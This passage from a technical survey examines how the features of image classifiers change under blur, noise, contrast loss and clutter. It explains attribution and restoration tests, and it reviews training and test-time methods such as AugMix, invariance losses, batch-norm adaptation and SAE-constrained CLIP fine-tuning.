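Ranking the features by how much they changed shows which are fragile, and ranking them by their terms in this sum shows which lowered the score. The two rankings can differ, as they do for these invented features in a picture of a dog.

| Feature | Clean response | Altered response | Share kept | Weight for "dog" | Cost to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.4 |
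| Dog head | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The fur feature loses more of its response than the dog-head feature by any measure, but this lowers the correct class's score by only 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, compared with 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the dog-head feature. The fur feature's loss matters less here because the readout gives it much less weight.

Restoring each feature separately to its clean value checks the attribution. Suppose "dog" led "fox" by 1.2 on the clean picture and trails by 0.7 on the altered one, while the score for "fox" didn't change. Setting the fur feature back to 10 leaves "dog" behind by 0.3, but setting the dog-head feature back to 4 puts "dog" ahead by 0.8 and corrects the answer.

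The ranking of features can depend on which class "dog" is compared with. If the dog-head feature also had a weight of 0.4 for "fox", losing it would lower both scores and reduce the lead of "dog" over "fox" by only 3 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.3. The fur feature, with no weight for "fox", would then matter slightly more. It is therefore best to use the difference between a feature's weights for the correct class and for the class that overtook it. This difference also accounts for errors caused by clutter, where "dog" may lose because a bicycle feature has become active. Setting the bicycle feature back to its clean value would correct the answer even if the clutter had left every dog feature unchanged.

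In the last layer, the sum predicts how restoring a feature will change the scores, so restoring it mainly checks the arithmetic. Restoration is more informative in earlier layers, where features pass through nonlinear steps before they reach the scores. There the tester can replace $w_k$ with the gradient, the rate at which the lead changes with the feature. But the gradient describes only small changes, and a feature that falls from 4 to 1 may cross a threshold on the way. The tester therefore puts the clean values of the top-ranked features into the altered run, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.

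That figure needs a baseline, because restoring all features brings back all of the accuracy. Suppose a layer has 512 channels and the tester restores the top 20. A random set of 20 contains about 4% of the channels, so in a purely linear readout it would bring back about 4% of the lost score on average. The top 20 should do far better than most random sets. A stricter comparison uses random sets whose responses changed by about as much as those of the top 20, to test whether the readout weights matter beyond the size of the change. As with specificity and tolerance, the tester needs to choose the features using one half of the pictures and restore them on the other half.

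After a position shift, the tester has to move the clean feature map to match the object's new position before inserting it, or the response to the dog will appear where the dog used to be. To restore an SAE feature, the tester multiplies the drop in its activation by its decoder direction and adds the result to the altered activations, which leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. In every case, the mixture of clean and altered values may be one that no real picture would produce. The test therefore shows which features can correct the network's answer when restored, but it is weaker evidence of how the network would behave if those features had been tolerant of the change from the start.

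### When feature changes cancel

Some feature changes raise the correct class's score. If a wheel feature with a negative weight for "dog" stops responding as a picture of a dog loses contrast, the score for "dog" rises. Restoring every feature that changed a lot would undo these helpful changes as well as the harmful ones.

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, studies this cancellation. He changes the background texture of photographs and multiplies each unit's change by the readout's sensitivity to that unit, which gives a signed contribution $t_k$. The interference ratio then compares the combined effect with the separate contributions:

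$$R=\frac{\left(\sum_k t_k\right)^2}{\sum_k t_k^2}.$$

In the dog example, the contributions of −0.4 and −1.5 reinforce each other, so $R$ is 3.61/2.41, or about 1.5. If the first were +0.4, they would partly cancel and $R$ would be 1.21/2.41, or about 0.5. $R$ averages 1 when the signs are random and is 0 when the contributions cancel completely.

The output can be sensitive to a change even when the ratio is low. Contributions of 3 and −1 have a net effect of 2 and a ratio of 0.4, while contributions of 6 and −3 have a larger net effect, 3, but a lower ratio, 0.2. Shu found this pattern when he blurred the input of a ResNet-18 that classifies cat and dog breeds. He grouped units by whether their weights for the predicted class were positive or negative. The ratio for the two groups fell from 0.906 to 0.619, so they cancelled more of each other's contributions. Yet the absolute strength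 of the background's combined contribution, in squared units, rose from 0.00351 to 0.00559, and the network's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. Someone who saw only the ratio might conclude that blur had made the network better at ignoring backgrounds.

The ratio also depends on how the researcher groups the units. Contributions of 2, 2, 2, −1 and −1 give a ratio of 16/14, or 1.14, when each unit is counted separately. Adding up the positive and negative contributions first gives 6 and −2, with a ratio of 16/40, or 0.4. In 248 of 444 pet photographs, Shu found that the same background change produced reinforcement among the 512 individual channels but cancellation between the positive and negative groups. A claim that features "cancel" therefore needs to state the grouping. It also needs a random control, because changes in background texture cancelled strongly in a vision transformer, but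 no more than random changes to the activations did.

Shu also tested partial restoration in the same kind of transformer. He chose two groups of 384 units using one set of bird photographs. On 264 other photographs, he moved each group's response to the background change 10% of the way back to its clean value and measured how this altered the background's effect on two comparisons between classes. Adjusting the first group increased the effect on the first comparison by 0.00019, on the scale of the class scores, and reduced the effect on the second by 0.00011. Adjusting the second group reduced the effect on the first comparison by 0.00008 and increased the effect on the second by 0.00041.

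The effects are tiny, as expected from a 10% adjustment, and the work is a preprint by a single researcher. But the reversal occurred in the same units on the same pictures. This supports the advice to choose the pair of classes before ranking anything, since a group of features can help keep the answer "dog" from changing to "fox" while making a change to "wolf" more likely.

### Class clusters under noise

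Another way to examine the network is to check whether pictures of the same class still produce similar activations. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, did this with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and then on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They took 200 test pictures, 20 per class, and joined any two whose activation vectors were closer than a threshold. As the threshold rises, pictures join into clusters, which merge until only one is left. In a well-organised layer, each class forms its own cluster long before the classes merge.

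Two scores measure clustering errors. Purity is the share of pictures that belong to the majority class of their cluster, so it falls when dogs and cats merge. Homogeneity is the share of pictures in their class's largest cluster, so it falls when dogs are split across clusters. If 12 of the 20 dogs are in one cluster and 8 in another, homogeneity for dogs is 0.6, even if neither cluster contains a cat. On clean pictures, homogeneity was about 0.05 in the early and middle layers and 0.87 in the last.

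Noise made the classes merge sooner. Random noise on every pixel blurred the boundaries between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 91.5%. Salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels made most classes collapse into a few large clusters at low thresholds and reduced accuracy to 62.0%. Fragmentation appeared when Athreya and Rosen stored the network's weights at lower precision and left the images unchanged. Homogeneity in the last layer then fell from 0.85 to 0.80, while accuracy fell only to 94.0%.

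The merging is visible in diagrams of a small sample, and the method is sensitive to stray pictures. Because it joins clusters through their closest members, one noisy picture halfway between the dogs and the cats can connect two otherwise well-separated groups. Like Cai and colleagues' angle, the distance the researchers used does not detect a loss that shrinks every response by the same proportion. It also counts every direction in the layer, including those the readout hardly uses.

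Clusters also can't be used to identify the features responsible, but restoring clean feature values could identify them. A tester could replace the top-ranked features' values in the noisy run with their clean values, leave the other features unchanged, and check whether the dogs and cats separate again at the threshold that separated them on clean pictures. If they separate but the answers are still wrong, the remaining problem is in directions that affect the readout more than they affect the clusters.

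## Training and test-time methods that make features more robust

Restoring a feature's clean value by hand can correct the network's answer in an experiment, but keeping the feature stable in ordinary use requires changing the network. Earlier sections covered blurred subsampling to reduce aliasing, divisive normalization to handle low contrast, and a penalty on class selectivity. Other methods change the training images, the training objective, the statistics the network uses at test time, or how much particular features can change during fine-tuning. Researchers have judged most of these methods by accuracy, which can rise without any feature becoming more tolerant.

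### AugMix and other changes to the training images

Augmentation trains a network on altered copies of images with their original labels. It works well when the alterations match those in the test, as when Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner retrained networks on low-contrast images, but it can make a network less robust to other alterations. According to *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), training with Gaussian noise makes a network more robust to that noise but less robust to low contrast and fog, possibly because the network learns to ignore weak responses, which noise produces everywhere and low-contrast objects produce too.

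Networks also tend to memorise the particular distortions in their training images. To avoid this, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, generate a new random mixture every time the network sees an image:

1. Build three chains of one to three random operations each, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels.
2. Run the original image through each chain separately, and add up the three results with random weights that sum to 1.
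3. Blend this mixture with the original image in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered copy.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.8 and the three chains turn it into 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is 0.41. If the original makes up 60% of the final blend, the pixel ends up at $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.41\approx0.64$. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, and blending limits this damage while keeping the variety.

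The network then makes a prediction for the original and for both copies. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the three lists of class probabilities and $M$ is their average, the loss is

$$\text{cross-entropy}(p_1)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_1\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_3\Vert M]\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The second part, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when all three predictions agree. In a network with only two classes, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for "dog" would make it about 0.11. It acts on the predictions alone, so a network can satisfy it with features that still change a great deal.

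The table shows results in percent for ResNet-50. "Blurred pooling" is Zhang's remedy for aliasing. The ordinary network has a higher mCE here than the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported, so the results in the table are comparable only with each other.

| Version | Clean error | mCE | Contrast corruption error | Translation flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 80.6 | 79 | 43 |
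| Blurred pooling | 23.0 | 73.4 | 68 | 34 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 58 | 25 |

Multiplying these ratios by AlexNet's rates gives the actual rates. AugMix lowers the error rate on faded photographs from about 67% to 49%, and the share of one-pixel shifts that change the prediction from about 4.7% to 2.8%.

The contrast gain is better evidence of general robustness than the translation gain, because AugMix's training operations include shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out operations that change contrast, brightness or sharpness. However, blending a picture with a shifted copy of itself lays dark areas over light ones and lowers the contrast, so the network may have been trained on faded pictures indirectly.

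Most of the benefit comes from the variety of the images. On the degraded CIFAR-10 photographs, a Wide ResNet's error rate was 26.9% with ordinary training and 17.0% with random chains alone. Adding the agreement term to the chains reduced it to 14.7%, mixing without the agreement term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. The full method requires the network to process three versions of every image, and someone has to check that no operation changes the right answer. Swapping colours, for example, can make one species of bird look like another.

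### Training with only some categories altered

A network trained on blurred dogs may recognise them because its features tolerate blur, or for some other reason. *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (Zaidi, Boix and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities. If a feature for fur tolerates blur, it should do so on any furry animal, so a network with blur-tolerant features should recognise blurred cats even if the only blurred animals in its training were dogs.

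Researchers trained networks on every category in a collection. During training, they altered images from some categories half of the time and never altered images from the rest. In every test, the network chose among all the categories. They measured accuracy on altered test images from both groups of categories, then trained new networks with more and more categories in the altered group.

One set of networks, based on AlexNet, learned to recognise the faces of 388 people in pictures with 12 kinds of alteration: two colour changes, two kinds of noise, two rotations (90° and 180°), a squeeze to half width, and five filters, including blur and a high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail. The other networks were ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, with blur, high-pass filtering and the same two kinds of noise.

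For each unit in the next-to-last layer, the researchers compared its response $r$ to an image with its response $r'$ to the altered version:

$$h=1-\left|\frac{r'-r}{r'+r}\right|.$$

A unit scores 1 if it keeps its full response, 0.67 if it loses half, and 0 if it stops responding. The unit's invariance is the average of $h$ over only the images that activate it, because a unit that responds to neither version of an image would otherwise count as perfectly invariant. To decide what counts as active, the researchers scaled every unit's responses to between 0 and 1 and chose the highest threshold at which setting all lower responses to zero reduced accuracy by only about 1%. The threshold was 0.1 for the face networks and 0.05 for the ImageNet networks, and only 1% to 20% of images then activated a given unit.

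When only a few categories appeared altered in training, the networks recognised altered images of those categories almost perfectly, even though their units were hardly invariant to the alterations. They failed on altered images from the other categories, mostly assigning them to one of the few categories that were altered in training. The networks had apparently learned to use the alteration as a clue to the category, just as a network could use blur alone to answer "dog" if only dogs were blurred in training.

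Adding categories to the altered group removed this shortcut. Accuracy on the altered group fell to an ordinary level, accuracy on altered images of the other categories rose, and the units became more invariant. Their invariance was nearly the same for images from both groups, except when the altered group was small. Across the networks, accuracy on the categories never altered in training increased with the units' invariance, but accuracy on the altered group could be high without it. The journal version of the study, *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, concludes that invariant features do not always drive robustness.

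Networks trained on blurred or high-pass-filtered images of some categories also handled those changes well in categories they had never seen altered. Training on rotated images raised accuracy on rotated images of the other categories by only a few percent, and the benefit of training on squeezed images fell in between. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that this is because rotating or squeezing an object rearranges its parts, whereas blurring leaves them in place. Networks needed to see colour changes in very few categories to tolerate them in the rest, probably because ordinary photographs already vary in colour.

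None of the 12 alterations is a position shift, a loss of contrast or added clutter, though one of the filters inverts contrast, making dark areas light. A loss of contrast leaves an object's parts in place, as blur does, so tolerance of it might spread in the same way. A position shift is harder to classify because it moves the object but keeps its parts in the same arrangement.

### Crediting the features when the readout has adapted

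Accuracy on altered images can rise without the features becoming more robust, and overlooking this is the most common mistake in judging an intervention. In an invented network, a dog-head feature loses most of its response when the image is blurred, and another feature responds to blur itself. The readout gives the dog-head feature a weight of 0.5 for "dog" throughout. Training on blurred dogs changes only the weight of the blur feature, from 0 to 0.5. This raises the "dog" score for blurred images, but the dog-head feature is as sensitive to blur as before.

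| Picture | Dog-head feature | Blur feature | "Dog" score before | "Dog" score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Blurred dog | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Blurred cat | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The score for a blurred dog quadruples, so a benchmark of blurred dogs would show a large improvement, even though the dog-head feature still loses 80% of its response. The change in the readout is visible with blurred cats, which now score 3 for "dog".

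Zaidi and colleagues don't explain how their networks coped without invariant units, and they didn't measure the readout. A network could reweight its existing features, or it could learn a second set that responds only to altered objects. Freezing the original network's features and retraining only the last layer's weights on altered images would show how much of the gain in accuracy the readout could explain. If this retraining produces most of the gain, the gain isn't evidence that the features improved.

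### Training on altered objects from every class

A network that sees every class altered during training can't use the alteration as a clue to the class. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, trained networks this way on untextured, computer-rendered objects against a black background. The objects came from ten classes, including buses, bottles and knives. Biscione and Bowers trained separate networks on changes in position, size, rotation, brightness, contrast and viewpoint, then tested them on ten classes the networks had never seen.

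Seven of the architectures were ordinary classifiers, from AlexNet to DenseNet-201. The researchers compared the networks' activations instead of retraining them on the new classes, which could have erased what they had learned. They showed a network an altered object and five altered candidates, and checked whether the candidate with the most similar activations was the same object. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time for every transformation except viewpoint, for which they were right about 70% of the time.

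An eighth network learned without class labels. It turned each of two pictures into a list of 512 numbers and used the differences between the lists to judge whether the pictures showed the same object. The table gives its accuracy on the new classes, where guessing gives 50%. The last column is for photographs of real objects with the colour and background removed.

| Transformation | Trained without it, rendered objects | Trained with it, rendered objects | Trained with it, photographs |
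|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 50.6 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| Contrast | 52.2 | 97.9 | 93.3 |
| Viewpoint | 50.9 | 82.7 | 66.7 |

Training on five objects per class was enough to make the classifiers tolerant of a transformation, but only the one in the training images. For example, training on shifted objects didn't help with contrast changes. The one exception was that training on brightness changes helped with contrast changes, and vice versa.

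Tolerance of rotation spread to new classes in Biscione and Bowers' experiment but hardly did in Zaidi and colleagues'. The most likely reason is a difference in the share of categories that were altered. Zaidi and colleagues increased the share and the number of altered categories together, so either could have mattered. Biscione and Bowers used only ten classes but altered all of them, which suggests that the share matters more. However, their objects were also much simpler, and a plain grey bus on black may be easier to recognise when rotated than a face.

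Biscione and Bowers suggest that suitable training images could build tolerance of clutter in the same way, but they didn't test this. Volokitin and colleagues trained networks with flankers, but this helped only at the spacing used in training.

### Objectives that pull an image and its altered copy together

Another approach is to reward similar features directly. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, put several altered copies of each image into every training batch and added a term to the loss for each layer:

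$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=\frac{\text{sum over images of the mean difference between copies of that image}}{\text{mean difference between all pictures in the batch}}.$$

The difference between two pictures is the average squared difference between their activations. For each image, the difference between its copies is divided by the difference between pictures in general, so an image contributes 0.25 if these are 2 and 8. Without this division, the network could lower the term by shrinking all its activations. Classification made up 90% of the total loss and the new terms 10%, with ten times as much weight on the last layer as on the first.

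The method was tested on a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with random shifts, rotations, and changes of brightness and contrast. Ordinary training on these altered images left the network's features no more invariant than the raw pixels. With the new terms, invariance rose from layer to layer, except in the last layer. Accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 91.5% for ordinary training, and training took about 10% longer. The two networks had similar accuracy but very different features, which is further evidence that accuracy can't show how invariant features are.

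The finding about ordinary training depends partly on the measure. Biscione and Bowers dispute a similar result by Hernández-García and König, arguing that distances based on squared differences underestimate invariance. If two units' responses halve, from 10 and 4 to 5 and 2, the average squared difference is 14.5, but the cosine similarity is still 1 because it ignores a loss that is proportional across units. Absolute and relative tolerance differ in a similar way for a single feature.

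The new terms can also make features less specific. The denominator stops the network from giving every picture the same activations, but the activations for two breeds of dog could still become indistinguishable while those for dogs and mugs remain far apart. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 wouldn't reveal this loss, because "dog" is a single class there.

### Fine-tuning a vision transformer on blur and noise

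In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined the inside of a transformer before and after training it on blurred or noisy photographs. They call this training "adversarial", although the blur and noise are ordinary corruptions, not attacks designed to harm the network.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four networks on adversarial attacks using CIFAR-10. The average error on degraded images fell only from 29.0% to 27.2%, while the error on clean images rose from 5.4% to 17.3%. They report that this kind of training also tends to take about ten times as long as standard training.

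Gao and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs each. They blurred the photographs for three of the copies, using a stronger blur for each, and added noise in the same way for the other three. On 1,000 new blurred photographs, accuracy was 64.9% for the original model and 75.3% for the copy trained on the strongest blur. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed. Training on one type of distortion didn't help with the other.

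The researchers applied the model's final classifier to the activations of earlier layers to see when the answer emerged. After fine-tuning, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer, and the advantage of the best copies appeared in the middle to late layers. The researchers also trained SAEs on the next-to-last layer of each model and compared the SAE activations for each clean patch with those for its blurred version. The similarities had nearly the same distribution in the original and fine-tuned models. The researchers conclude that the gain may not be closely tied to changes in the features.

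This fits the idea that the model learned to make better use of similar features, but the measurement could miss a real change. It gives one similarity per patch for the whole dictionary, so a few important features could become more tolerant without changing that similarity much. The comparison also covered only the patches, while the model classifies from an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches through attention. Measuring single features at the class token as well would show whether the improvement happened there.

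### Re-estimating batch-normalization statistics

Some robustness is available without any training. Batch normalization stores a mean and standard deviation computed from clean training images. In the earlier contrast example these were 4 and 2, so when halving the contrast reduced a channel's activation from 10 to 5, its normalized response fell from 3 to 0.5.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replace the stored values with statistics from the test images, which need no labels. If every test image is at half contrast, the channel's mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. The activation of 5 then becomes $(5-2)/1=3$, as in the clean image.

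A small batch gives unreliable statistics, so the method can blend them with the stored ones. If there are $n$ test images and the stored statistics count as $N$ images, the test statistics get a weight of $w=n/(n+N)$, and the layer uses

$$\text{mean}=(1-w)\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+w\,\mu_{\text{test}},\qquad \text{variance}=(1-w)\,\sigma^2_{\text{stored}}+w\,\sigma^2_{\text{test}}.$$

With $N=16$, the example becomes:

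| Test images | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 1.73 | 0.96 |
| 48 | 2.5 | 1.32 | 1.89 |
| Very many | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For an ordinary ResNet-50, full adaptation lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 62.2%. Adapting to a single image lowered it to 71.4%, and 16 to 32 images were enough for most of the gain. All 25 standard networks that Schneider and colleagues tested improved, typically by about 10 points. The method also adds to the benefit of augmentation, lowering the mCE of a network trained with AugMix from 65.3% to 51.0%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* also reports significant gains from correcting batch normalization statistics.

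Schneider and colleagues conclude that the corrupted images still contain the features the network relies on. If the corruption had destroyed them, correcting each channel's mean and scale couldn't have restored the network's correct answers. Many channels had apparently lost absolute tolerance while keeping much of their relative tolerance. The correction returns their responses to the size that later layers were trained on.

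The correction fails when the images in a batch are not all corrupted in the same way. Suppose half the images in the example are clean and half are faded. The mean is then 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the clean activation of 10 becomes 3.7 and the faded one becomes 1.1. Neither matches the 3 that later layers received in training. When the researchers shuffled all the corruptions of ImageNet-C together, the error rate was about 61% with or without adaptation.

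Adaptation also hardly helped on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. The error rate fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%, and on ImageNet-A it stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues take this to mean that the features are the main problem in those datasets. The method therefore looks more promising for a uniform loss of contrast than for clutter, which differs from picture to picture.

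Adaptation may have nothing left to correct in networks with better training images. A network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images gained only 0.1 points from adaptation, and a larger version lost 1.6 points. The method also doesn't apply to standard vision transformers, because their layer normalization computes new statistics for every patch.

Adaptation can mislead anyone testing a single feature, because such a test often uses only images of the feature's preferred object. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images so that each batch contains a mixture of classes. If every image in the batch shows a dog and the dog-head channel's activation averages 10, the adapted layer subtracts 10, and a typical dog gives 0. Testers can avoid this by computing the statistics from a varied set of images with the same alteration, then freezing them before testing the feature.

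### Fine-tuning CLIP without replacing its features

Fine-tuning can also destroy robustness that a model already has. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, use an SAE to limit this damage. They train the SAE on the image vectors of the original CLIP and then freeze it. During fine-tuning, each training image passes through both the original model and the one being trained. Let $\Delta\mathbf r$ be the difference between the two image vectors and $\Delta\mathbf s$ the difference between their SAE activations. The method, called SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the classification loss:

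$$\lambda_1\,\lVert\Delta\mathbf r-W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta\mathbf s\rVert^2+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k=0}|s_k|.$$

The first penalty is small when the SAE's dictionary can represent the change in the image vector. The second applies to each of the $p$ SAE features that was inactive for this image in the original model ($s^0_k=0$) but is now active. Features that were already active can grow or shrink freely. In one example, the original model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and its schooner feature was stronger than its pirate-ship feature. After SAE-FT, the pirate-ship feature was stronger and the classification was correct, but the schooner feature was still active.

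The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and with a simpler penalty on the squared size of $\Delta\mathbf r$. "Shifted sets" is the average accuracy on four other image collections: artistic renditions, sketches, unusually hard photographs and newly collected photographs. The last two columns show how well the original SAE still fits.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shifted sets (%) | Share of SAE features kept | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained |
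|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 0.19 | 1.28 |
| Squared-change penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from keeping the image vectors close to the original ones, which the simpler penalty does just as well. SAE-FT's 0.1-point advantage on the shifted sets is no larger than the variation between training runs. SAE-FT did better on wildlife photographs that the original CLIP handled badly, scoring 38.1 against 34.7 on the part of the test set that differed from the training images. It requires an extra SAE and a second model running during training, but neither is needed once the model is in use.

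None of these tests varies position, contrast or clutter separately, so they don't show whether keeping a feature also makes it more tolerant. The second penalty could even stop a feature from improving. Suppose the training images include faded dogs, and the dog-head feature in the original model is silent for one of them. The penalty then discourages the feature from responding to that picture. Using the clean version of the picture to decide which features count as silent should avoid this, though Morelli and colleagues don't try it.

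Using the same SAE before and after fine-tuning can give misleading comparisons. In these measurements, the original SAE's errors after ordinary fine-tuning were larger than the variation it was supposed to explain. A tester who kept using it would conclude that most of the model's features had disappeared, when the SAE may just no longer fit the model.

### A before-and-after check

A fair comparison uses the same images and features and controls for extra training. Before the intervention, the tester sets aside the test images, which include some transformations and categories absent from the altered training images. The control is a copy of the network trained for equally long on unaltered images, because further training changes features by itself.

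Next, the tester must match features between the two networks. After light fine-tuning, most units keep their place and role, but this is worth confirming by correlating each unit's responses to clean photographs before and after. For SAE features, the original dictionary is usable only if it reconstructs the new activations about as well as the old ones. Otherwise, the tester can train one SAE on activations from both networks, or train a new one and match features by their responses to the same images.

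The tester then takes five measurements on both networks:

- **Tolerance** of each feature, both absolute and relative, for each transformation separately.
- **Specificity** of each feature, using the sparseness index on a separate set of photographs at full contrast.
- **Clean accuracy**, for each class as well as overall.
- **Accuracy on transformations left out of training**, such as clutter for a network trained on faded pictures.
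- **Accuracy on altered images of categories that never appeared altered in training.**

Specificity is on the list because a feature can gain tolerance by becoming less selective, as a unit does when its threshold falls.

The table lists some likely results when accuracy on altered images of the trained categories has risen.

| Feature tolerance | Specificity | Altered images of other categories | Likeliest explanation |
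|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same | Better | The features have become more robust |
| Higher | Lower | Better | The features have become more tolerant by responding to more things |
| Same | Same | No better, or worse | The network uses the alteration as a clue to the category |
| Same | Same | Better | The readout has learned to use weakened responses |

The cases in the last two rows are the easiest to miss when looking only at accuracy on the trained categories. In either case, retraining only the original network's readout on the same altered images should reproduce much of the gain. When feature tolerance has risen, the tester can check whether this contributes to the accuracy gain by putting the improved features' old values back into the new network, one group at a time. If accuracy on altered images hardly drops, the features became more robust, but something else improved the answers.
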